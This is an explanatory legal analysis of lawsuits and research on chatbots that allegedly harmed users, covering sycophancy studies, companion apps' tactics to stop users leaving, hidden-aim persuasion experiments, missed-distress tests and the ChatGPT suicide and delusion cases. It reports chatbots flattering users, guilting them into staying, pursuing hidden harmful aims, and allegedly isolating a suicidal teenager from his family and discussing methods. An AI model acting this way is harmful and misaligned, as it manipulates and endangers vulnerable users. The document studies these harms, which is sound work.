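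Insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy that protect directors and professionals. These changes probably came too late to affect claims over Sewell's death under a general liability policy, since such policies usually cover injuries that occur while they are in force, even if the family sues later. They matter more for people harmed by a chatbot in 2026 or later.

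Plaintiffs can also reduce their chances of an insurance payment by alleging deliberate manipulation. That allegation may be more persuasive to a jury, but policies generally do not cover harm that the company intended. A negligence claim, which alleges that the company failed to test or control its characters, carries less risk of losing coverage.

Suppose the invented man's damages are $400,000, all for hospital bills and lost earnings, and the app company is insolvent and uninsured. A jury finds him 25% responsible, the app company 55% and the model firm 20%. Under Florida's rule, he could collect $80,000 from the model firm. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, so he could collect $300,000 from the same firm there.

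## Evidence that chatbots manipulate users

A jury has to decide what the chatbot did to the user before it can divide responsibility among the user, the app company and the model firm. Lawyers and journalists often confuse three claims: that a design manipulates people on average, that a particular chatbot manipulated a particular user, and that the manipulation caused the injury. These claims need different evidence. Experiments are good at measuring average effects, because researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and compare the results. A court would mainly have to read the invented man's conversations to find out whether the app manipulated him. It would also need his medical history, and some idea of what he would have done without the manipulation, to find out whether the manipulation put him in hospital.

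Nearly all the research measures average effects. Most of it looks at beliefs, intentions or minutes of use rather than illness, because no ethics board would approve a trial designed to make people ill.

### How training on approval produces flattery

The best-documented case of a model becoming more sycophantic comes from its developer, OpenAI. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI scores a model's replies during training with several "reward signals", which may include accuracy, safety, and whether users like the answer. The balance among these signals shapes how the model behaves.

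In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings ChatGPT users give. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

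A plaintiff would be most interested in what happened before the release. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but new versions did not have to pass a test for it. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It had used user approval both to train the model and to check the result, and such a check will usually miss a fault that users like.

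After publishing this account on 2 May 2025, OpenAI could hardly argue that it did not know the risk. Scott Winters, the former pastor who is suing it, had his pulmonary embolism ten weeks later. But the account is limited as evidence, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and identified nobody who had been harmed. The faulty version was also public for only a few days, although ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Someone whose harmful conversations took place in another month needs evidence about the version they used. Plaintiffs often blame the chatbot's memory feature. OpenAI said it had seen stored information make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

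Other companies' models flatter people too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

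The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its effect, which weakens the case for relying on a label as the main safeguard. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, so a company that trains its models on user approval has a commercial reason to keep them sycophantic.

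Part of the difference may come from what the sycophantic replies were compared with. In at least two of the experiments, the non-sycophantic reply told people they were in the wrong, so the results combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. In a single-conversation test with 1,099 people, the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. The two teams asked different questions, so their results do not flatly contradict each other, but flattery alone may affect people's judgement less than the larger figures suggest.

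### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

The distinction between design and expression in Megan Garcia's suit was hard to apply to a character that begs the user to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how common such behaviour is. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps.

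Chatbots used six tactics to keep users from leaving: complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and writing as if they could physically hold the user back. On five of the six apps studied, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one of these tactics. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used any. That result could help a plaintiff, who often has to show that a safer design was possible.

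The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They recruited 1,161 American adults to talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot they had built, then had each person say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five of the tactics, chosen at random. People who received the polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. All five tactics kept people longer. The most effective was a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept them for 98 seconds. The paper's headline claim of a 14-fold increase refers to the number of messages people sent, not to time.

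Participants' ratings suggest that curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept them in the conversation. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. This is fairly strong evidence that the design manipulates people on average, because it delayed their departure without adding to their enjoyment.

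The study by De Freitas and colleagues is weak evidence of harm, because staying in a chat for another 82 seconds does not injure anyone. The participants were paid adults who had just met the chatbot and said goodbye when the researchers told them to. A follow-up with 1,160 people found the teaser equally effective after five minutes and after fifteen, but neither chat length resembles a relationship that has lasted months. The researchers also could not tell whether the apps' behaviour came from training, from written instructions or from something nobody had planned, so a plaintiff would have to use discovery to find out.

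In their last experiment, they showed 1,137 people a short exchange and asked, among other things, how much the company deserved to be sued, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 17 after a neutral farewell, 17 after the teaser, and 37 when the chatbot wrote that it had grabbed the user by the arm. Jurors may well react to the crudest tactic and overlook the teaser, which works best.

### Hidden aims and changed beliefs

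The man in the invented case also came to believe something false about lithium and acted on it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in belief during everyday conversations with a chatbot. Its 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each chose an ordinary question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had secret instructions to pursue a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it or selling something. In others it had a secret but benign aim, or no secret aim.

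Giving a chatbot a hidden harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. The paper also reports an average change of 15.7 points, but this is a much weaker measure of manipulation because it counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. The researchers avoided dangerous subjects, measured beliefs immediately after the conversation and did not follow up with participants. A slight increase in trust in companies just after a conversation is weak evidence that a chatbot could lead someone to stop taking a psychiatric drug.

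Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and others in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Chatbots given only an aim were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological tactics. If that holds generally, a plaintiff does not need to find instructions to use manipulative tactics in a company's files, and an instruction to maximise sales or time in the app might be enough. The finding is less useful against a company whose model became manipulative through training, without any such instruction.

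In the longest trial, however, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people's views hardly changed when a chatbot tried to persuade them covertly over eight weeks. The researchers had first repeated the usual kind of experiment, in which 1,406 people each held one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Those conversations moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about a third of the typical spread of views.

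How the subject came up may explain much of the gap. People had to discuss basic income in the one-off conversation, whereas in the long trial the chatbot had to find openings for it in conversations about other things. Participants in the hidden-aims study chose the question themselves, so the model only had to influence a decision they were already considering. The invented man's case is closer to that study because he mentioned his prescription first. Political opinions may also be harder to shift than a private doubt. Still, the long trial is a good reason not to multiply the effect of one conversation by the number of weeks someone used an app.

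A chatbot's manner seems to matter less than the goal it is given. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the European Union talk for three minutes with a chatbot asking for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive tone, and emotional or rational arguments. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. The differences in donations among the eight groups were small enough to be due to chance. Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, with borderline statistical significance, even though people trusted them less and felt worse after talking to them.

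The paper warns that chatbots could be used to manipulate people, but its main result does not show whether a chatbot's personality changes people's decisions. Three minutes is short, the money was not real, and the study was too small to detect less than a medium-sized effect. In a separate check, people often failed to recognise the submissive personalities as submissive. Every version of the chatbot asked for a donation, so the experiment could not measure how persuasive the chatbots were compared with no appeal.

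### Whether personal data makes a model more persuasive

The evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot can manipulate users more effectively when it has information about them, as many complaints assume. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the most thorough test. Its researchers gave models facts about each participant, such as age, education, party and reasons for holding a view. They tried putting these facts in the prompt, training models on personalised conversations, and training a separate scoring model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised models, reports that personalisation in the earlier test had a small effect compared with the model's size, how the company trained it and which rhetorical strategy it used.

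A 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found that advertisements and health messages were more persuasive when a model matched them to the reader's personality. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4, given a few demographic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than human debaters. Because that comparison is between a machine and a person, it does not show on its own how much the facts contributed. Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict how far each participant's belief would move. Adding the participant's personality, values and background clearly improved only one model's predictions.

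These studies mostly used the kind of data an advertiser might buy. A companion chatbot may hold different data, such as a fear its user has confided to nobody else. None of the trials tested whether a model persuades people better by bringing up such a fear months later, and testing this ethically would be hard. An expert witness could not honestly tell a jury that research has shown the app's memory made its messages about lithium more effective. The man's lawyers could still argue that the messages were manipulative because they exploited a weakness he had revealed, whether or not a generic message would have worked as well.

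Personal data may also have effects that persuasion trials miss. *Tailored to you* describes earlier research in which personalisation made people see an AI system more as a friend than as a tool. A user who sees a chatbot as a friend might be slower to check its advice, but this is a guess, because the finding is about attitudes rather than behaviour.

### Heavy use and dependence

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest test of sycophancy, a three-week study of 1,364 American adults split into four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth used no chatbot. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral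 group.

Those effects are real but small. Participants in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse than that of the other chatbot groups. The effects were no stronger among participants with weak social ties, though the study was not designed for people with a serious mental illness. The researchers erased the chatbot's memory after every session, and a product that retains its memory might have a larger effect. The three-week study was also short compared with the use some plaintiffs describe.

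When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

In a different trial, which lasted four weeks and had 981 participants, those who used the assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). People often cite this trial as proof that heavy use makes users lonely, but it doesn't prove that, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, while participants largely decided for themselves how long to talk. Lonely people may have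 talked more. De Freitas and co-authors have found in other work that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, so even the direction of the average effect is in dispute. The effect may well differ between someone who chats for fifteen minutes a day and someone who chats all night.

### Missed distress and company figures

A chatbot can also fail a user by overlooking signs of trouble. Peart and colleagues tested this in June and July 2026. With three community mental health workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend. The user also makes five passing remarks that together suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version puts all the remarks in the last message, and the other spreads them through the conversation. Two of the workers set the minimum response they would expect, which ranged from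 gently suggesting help to putting the user's safety before the task.

The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met the standard 59% of the time when the remarks came together and 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick also fell to between 3% and 6%. Anthropic's models declined less. Claude Opus 5 met the standard 97% of the time with the remarks together and 87% with them spread out, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 68% and 59%. Spreading the remarks out made almost no difference to the response that the support workers thought right.

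This is evidence of poor safeguarding, not manipulation, because the models mostly just did the task. It could help a negligence claim by showing that a competent person would have noticed the pattern and that some models can notice it too. But the researchers tested the models without the instructions, memory and safety filters that companies add to their apps, so a defendant can argue that its product behaves differently. The scripted user also never answered when a model asked how they were.

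These results are a reason to read companies' own safety figures carefully. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5 followed its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania in 93% of test conversations, up from 27%. Peart and colleagues point out that the signs of distress in such tests are clear. A model can do well on them and still fail to detect distress in a user who mentions, over several hours, that he has stopped sleeping and that his neighbours are watching him.

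OpenAI has also estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about one million and half a million people, respectively. These figures are good evidence that the company knows many vulnerable people use its product. They cannot show that the product made anyone ill, because people in distress may seek out a chatbot and there is no comparable figure for similar people who don't use one. The company also decides what counts as a sign, and outsiders cannot check its count without access to the conversations.

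Surveys have a similar weakness. In a British poll of 2,000 adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of these, 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Both groups may be right, but they can't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

### From an average to one person's injury

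An average effect can sometimes support a conclusion about one person. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, some American courts have reasoned that if exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, it probably caused an exposed patient's illness. If 10 in 1,000 unexposed people fall ill and 25 in 1,000 exposed people do, then 15 of those 25, more than half, would have stayed well without the exposure.

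Nobody has comparable figures for chatbots and psychiatric admissions. The doubled odds in the hidden-aims study can't substitute for them because they concern beliefs, and doubled odds don't mean a doubled rate. If 30% of people would have moved towards the harmful belief anyway, doubled odds would raise the share to about 46%, and only about a third of those who moved would have done so because of the hidden aim.

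A psychiatrist's detailed case report can show that a kind of harm is possible, that it followed chatbot use, and how the patient's beliefs developed alongside the chatbot's replies. The report is more persuasive if the symptoms faded when the patient stopped using the chatbot and returned when the patient resumed. But case reports cannot show how common the harm is, because doctors write up striking cases and not the users who were fine. Lawsuits cannot show this either. Seven of the ten people in the suits that Frances and colleagues counted had died by suicide, but that proportion reflects which cases lead to lawsuits, not the risk to the average user.

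The conversation logs are the best evidence of whether a chatbot manipulated a particular person, but experts may read them differently. When two trained annotators in the hidden-aims study rated 17 conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale, they gave the same score only 35% of the time. Shen and colleagues ran several published automated methods for detecting manipulation on all their conversations, and almost none of the scores was related to how much people's beliefs had changed. An expert who reports that a program found manipulation in the logs is therefore describing the text, not its effect on the reader.

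A more useful test would be to rerun the conversation. If the app company had kept the version of the model that the invented man used, an expert could replay his messages a few hundred times with the memory feature on and off. If the remark about his doctor liking him dull appeared often with memory and almost never without it, that would be good evidence that the feature caused the manipulation. It would also help rebut a claim by the company that the remark was a freak output. The test depends on good records, so plaintiffs should ask the company early to preserve the model and its settings as well as the logs.

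To connect those messages to his injury, the man must prove what he would have done without them, and even a perfect replay could not show that. A court would look at whether he had stopped lithium before, what he told his family and his doctor, and whether he was already sleeping less and spending more when he brought up the prescription. If pharmacy records showed that he had missed a refill in the spring, the company's account of the illness would be much stronger, however manipulative the summer's messages were.

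## The ChatGPT suicide and delusion cases, from August 2025

The man in the invented case survived, so he can tell a jury what he would have done if the app had never mentioned lithium. In many of the suits against OpenAI, the only person who could answer that question has died, so lawyers on both sides have to argue about it using chat logs, medical records and what relatives remember.

### Raine v. OpenAI

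Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at sixteen. The following account comes from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, and no court has tested it.

Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and numbness, and said it calmed him to know that he could end his life. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in that thought. When he said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. By January 2025 it was discussing methods of suicide with him. Adam once wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave one.

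The reply about his brother closely fits the definition of manipulation, because it gave Adam no reason to trust his brother less and instead appealed to his loneliness. The answers about methods are a different problem. They may have been accurate, but ChatGPT should not have given them to a boy who had said he wanted to die. A firm refusal would prevent such answers, but OpenAI would have to change how the model treats people generally to prevent remarks like the one about his brother.

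The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which stored intimate details in a persistent memory, imitated human empathy, agreed with whatever he felt, and kept conversations going at any hour. They also criticize OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT should respond to users in crisis. In 2022 ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI allegedly instructed the model to give such users "a space" to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

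The Raines link the February change to a jump in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The jump is weaker evidence than it first appears, because by their own account ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January, and a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. The 2024 instruction supports their case better because it predates all the conversations.

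OpenAI can partly defend its instruction to stay in the conversation. An abrupt refusal may make a suicidal person feel rejected, and crisis counsellors learn to keep a caller talking. But counsellors do so to get the caller to safety, and they can send help. The instruction is much harder to defend if nobody will step in when the conversation gets worse.

The Raines also allege that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market and deliberately bypassed safety checks. They have sued unnamed employees and investors as John Does, and say the investors pressed for an early launch knowing it would cut testing short. If the Raines could prove that, those investors would have done more than provide money. The Raines need discovery to find out who the investors were and what they said.

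### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded to the complaint on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It added that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, he had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly turned to people he trusted, who ignored him.

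The company also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing".

The more than 100 referrals help OpenAI less than it might seem. Adam exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT over about seven months, so a jury would want to know when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote next. Giving a crisis number does little good if ChatGPT then answers the dangerous question. Each referral also suggests that the software had detected a sign of danger, and after so many, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

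On the day OpenAI filed its answer, it published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect. Earlier that autumn, its lawyers had asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees. Edelson called these requests despicable. They had an obvious legal purpose, because people who knew Adam could testify about his state of mind. A family that sues over a suicide should expect the defence to look into every part of the dead person's life.

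### From one suit to thirty-three

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concern the suicides of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, came to believe over three weeks of conversation that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics.

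The suits have much in common. Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) describes Altman's part in launching GPT-4o in almost the same words as the Raines' complaint, so the same documents and witnesses could serve both cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore asked for coordination, a Californian procedure in which one judge handles the preparatory stages of similar cases from different counties. Each case keeps its own facts and can still have its own trial. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Their motion is partisan and not very careful, since it gives Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another.

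OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, presumably because their case was the oldest and they had the most to lose from a delay. First County Bank, whose suit concerns killings by a ChatGPT user, also opposed it. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. He also paused them all, including any challenges to the complaints, until a permanent judge took over.

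OpenAI said in its *Update on mental health related work* that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect a number of new cases, and they followed. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from June, makes the same seven claims as the Raines: defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action. Wrongful death covers the family's own losses, and a survival action covers claims the dead person could have brought. In another suit that summer, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

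*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say they developed psychosis after months of conversation and are now recovering. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information.

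One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas unprompted. When Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and it later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. His conversations took place after OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts in response to the Raines' suit, so the case may show whether those changes were enough, and evidence about GPT-4o in early 2025 will be of limited use in it.

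By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There was no public sign of a demurrer ruling, trial date or settlement. More than fifteen months after the Raines sued, no California judge had publicly decided whether the law gives any of these plaintiffs a claim.

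### California's two tests for a design defect

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways for a plaintiff to prove a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had.

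This shift in the burden of proof is unusual in American law and helps plaintiffs a good deal, because the company has most of the evidence about its own design. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents rely on both tests and name safer alternatives.

The same court limited the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver had injured her ankles in a collision and blamed how her car's wheel and floor gave way. The court reasoned that everyone expects a car not to explode at a traffic light, but ordinary drivers don't know how a floor should perform in a particular kind of crash. Jurors must use the risk-benefit test when they would need an expert to tell them how safe a design ought to be.

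The risk-benefit test usually applies to memory, because users can see that ChatGPT remembers things but few have a settled expectation about how a stored confession of despair should affect a reply three months later. The one exception is when a user says on Monday that he plans to kill himself, and on Tuesday the chatbot talks to him as though he had never mentioned it. An ordinary person might well expect better from a product that remembers details as minor as his dog's name.

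ChatGPT's memory feature has real benefits, so a jury is unlikely to condemn all of it, and a plaintiff should instead attack how the company used it. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked Adam's decline and never stopped it. If so, OpenAI could have kept the memory and used it to make the model more cautious with him. The company could answer that keeping a record of which users seem suicidal would invade their privacy and produce many false alarms. That is a serious objection to sharing such a record with anyone, but it is less convincing if the model would only change how it replies to the user, because the application already stored what the user told it.

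Sycophancy fits the consumer expectations test better, at least in its extreme forms. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines rely on this test. They allege that ChatGPT offered to write the first draft of Adam's suicide note. Parents don't need an expert to tell them that a homework helper should not do that, and the example seems close to the car that explodes at a traffic light. Ordinary flattery fits the test less well, because people have no clear expectation about how often a chatbot should disagree with them, and many prefer one that seldom does.

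Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI would have to show the benefits of sycophancy. It could hardly argue that agreeing with a suicidal teenager has benefits, so it would probably defend a broader trait, such as warmth. It could argue that a colder model might drive away people who would tell nobody else how they feel. But *Barker* concerns the benefits of the challenged design, not of the product as a whole. ChatGPT's usefulness to hundreds of millions of people would not justify the design if OpenAI could have kept the warmth and removed the agreement with self-destructive ideas. Experts would have to address whether engineers could have separated the two in 2024.

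The best-known evidence that a less sycophantic ChatGPT was feasible is that OpenAI withdrew an especially sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. But OpenAI released that version two weeks after Adam died, so his parents need evidence about earlier ones. Plaintiffs who were talking to ChatGPT in late April 2025 can use the withdrawal more directly.

Both tests apply only to products, and OpenAI says in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service. The negligence claims do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

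### Whether OpenAI owed a duty to prevent a suicide

In negligence, the plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI owed a duty, and California's leading case on counselling and suicide appears to favour OpenAI. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of Grace Community Church in Los Angeles, talked to its pastors about his depression. In March 1979 he survived a suicide attempt and told two of the pastors in hospital that he was sorry it had failed. They told nobody, assuming the hospital staff knew how he felt. He died by suicide a few weeks later, and his parents sued the church.

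In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help, even if they foresee the danger. Earlier cases had imposed a duty on hospitals, which control their patients, and an appeal court had extended one to a psychiatrist treating an outpatient. The pastors had neither custody of Nally nor a professional relationship with him. Several doctors had also seen him, which weakened the link between the pastors' silence and his death. The judges feared that a duty would discourage people from offering help, and noted that the legislature had chosen not to license the clergy as counsellors.

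OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is at most a counsellor of this kind, and that it did more than the church by repeatedly referring Adam to help. The argument works well against a complaint that ChatGPT failed to act. Mathias Habib's father, for example, complains that it did not alert emergency services, and under *Nally* he would need to show a special relationship that required it to.

This argument is much weaker where the chatbot made the danger worse. The California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant must protect a victim from a danger it did not create only if it has a special relationship with him. A defendant whose own conduct created the risk owes the ordinary duty of care. The Raines allege that ChatGPT turned their son away from his family and discouraged him from letting anyone find out. Nobody proved anything comparable against the pastors.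 The court's worry about discouraging helpers also applies less to a company that sells subscriptions. It still has some force, because a company facing liability for every conversation about suicide might go back to refusing all such conversations.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, under which someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly. A plaintiff might argue that OpenAI took on such a task when it began to look for signs of self-harm and refer users to help. The plaintiff would normally have to show that OpenAI's carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on its protection. If courts accept such claims too readily, a company that never looks for signs of distress could face less liability than one that looks and sometimes misses them.

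*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) is the closest Californian case on harm caused by words. The parents of a nineteen-year-old blamed his suicide on songs by Ozzy Osbourne. The appeal court rejected their suit, mainly because of the First Amendment but also because Osbourne and his record company owed the young man no duty. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier, and there was no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners. A chatbot that answers one boy 300 times a day does interact with him in this way, so that reasoning counts against OpenAI.

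*McCollum* is less helpful to the four families who sued in November 2025 and rely on a criminal statute. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and these families argue that OpenAI broke this law and was therefore negligent. Shamblin's parents also rely on manslaughter law. *McCollum* required a specific intent to bring about the suicide. A court would not recognise intent in software, so a family would have to show that a person at OpenAI had it. Even extreme carelessness about what a model might write would not be enough.

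### Whether suicide breaks the chain of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the causal chain between the defendant's wrong and the death. Under the California rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a defendant who negligently causes a mental illness is not liable for the victim's suicide if the victim could still understand and control his actions, because the suicide is then his own independent act. The defendant is liable if the illness produced an impulse the victim could not control. A defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress is liable even without such an impulse, as long as the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A hospital responsible for preventing a patient's suicide also cannot escape liability by arguing that the suicide broke the causal chain.

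Months of messages about a plan help a family show that ChatGPT was involved, but they also make the death look deliberate, which is what the defence needs under *Tate*. A family that can prove a delusion is in a better position, because a deluded person is less able to control what he does. This may be one reason the coordination motion attributes an "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people in it, including Adam Raine, whose own lawyers did not write the motion.

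The families' better answer is that courts should treat encouragement like the hospital cases. A chatbot that discusses suicide with a depressed teenager is dangerous because he may kill himself. If that risk made the design careless, it makes little sense to say that his suicide excuses the design. American courts increasingly reason this way, but no California appeal court has applied the reasoning to a chatbot, and it is in OpenAI's interest to insist on the older rule.

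Even if the chain of causation is unbroken, the design must have been a substantial factor in the death. Californian jurors cannot find that it was if the same death would have happened without that design. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and his other sources of information matters most on this question.

### Earlier illness and the chat logs

An earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim. A defendant must pay for the injury it caused even if a healthier person would have suffered none. If it only made an existing illness worse, it pays for the worsening. A California judge would explain both rules to the jury in the case of the man with bipolar disorder. The man still has to show that some of the harm came from ChatGPT and not from an episode already under way.

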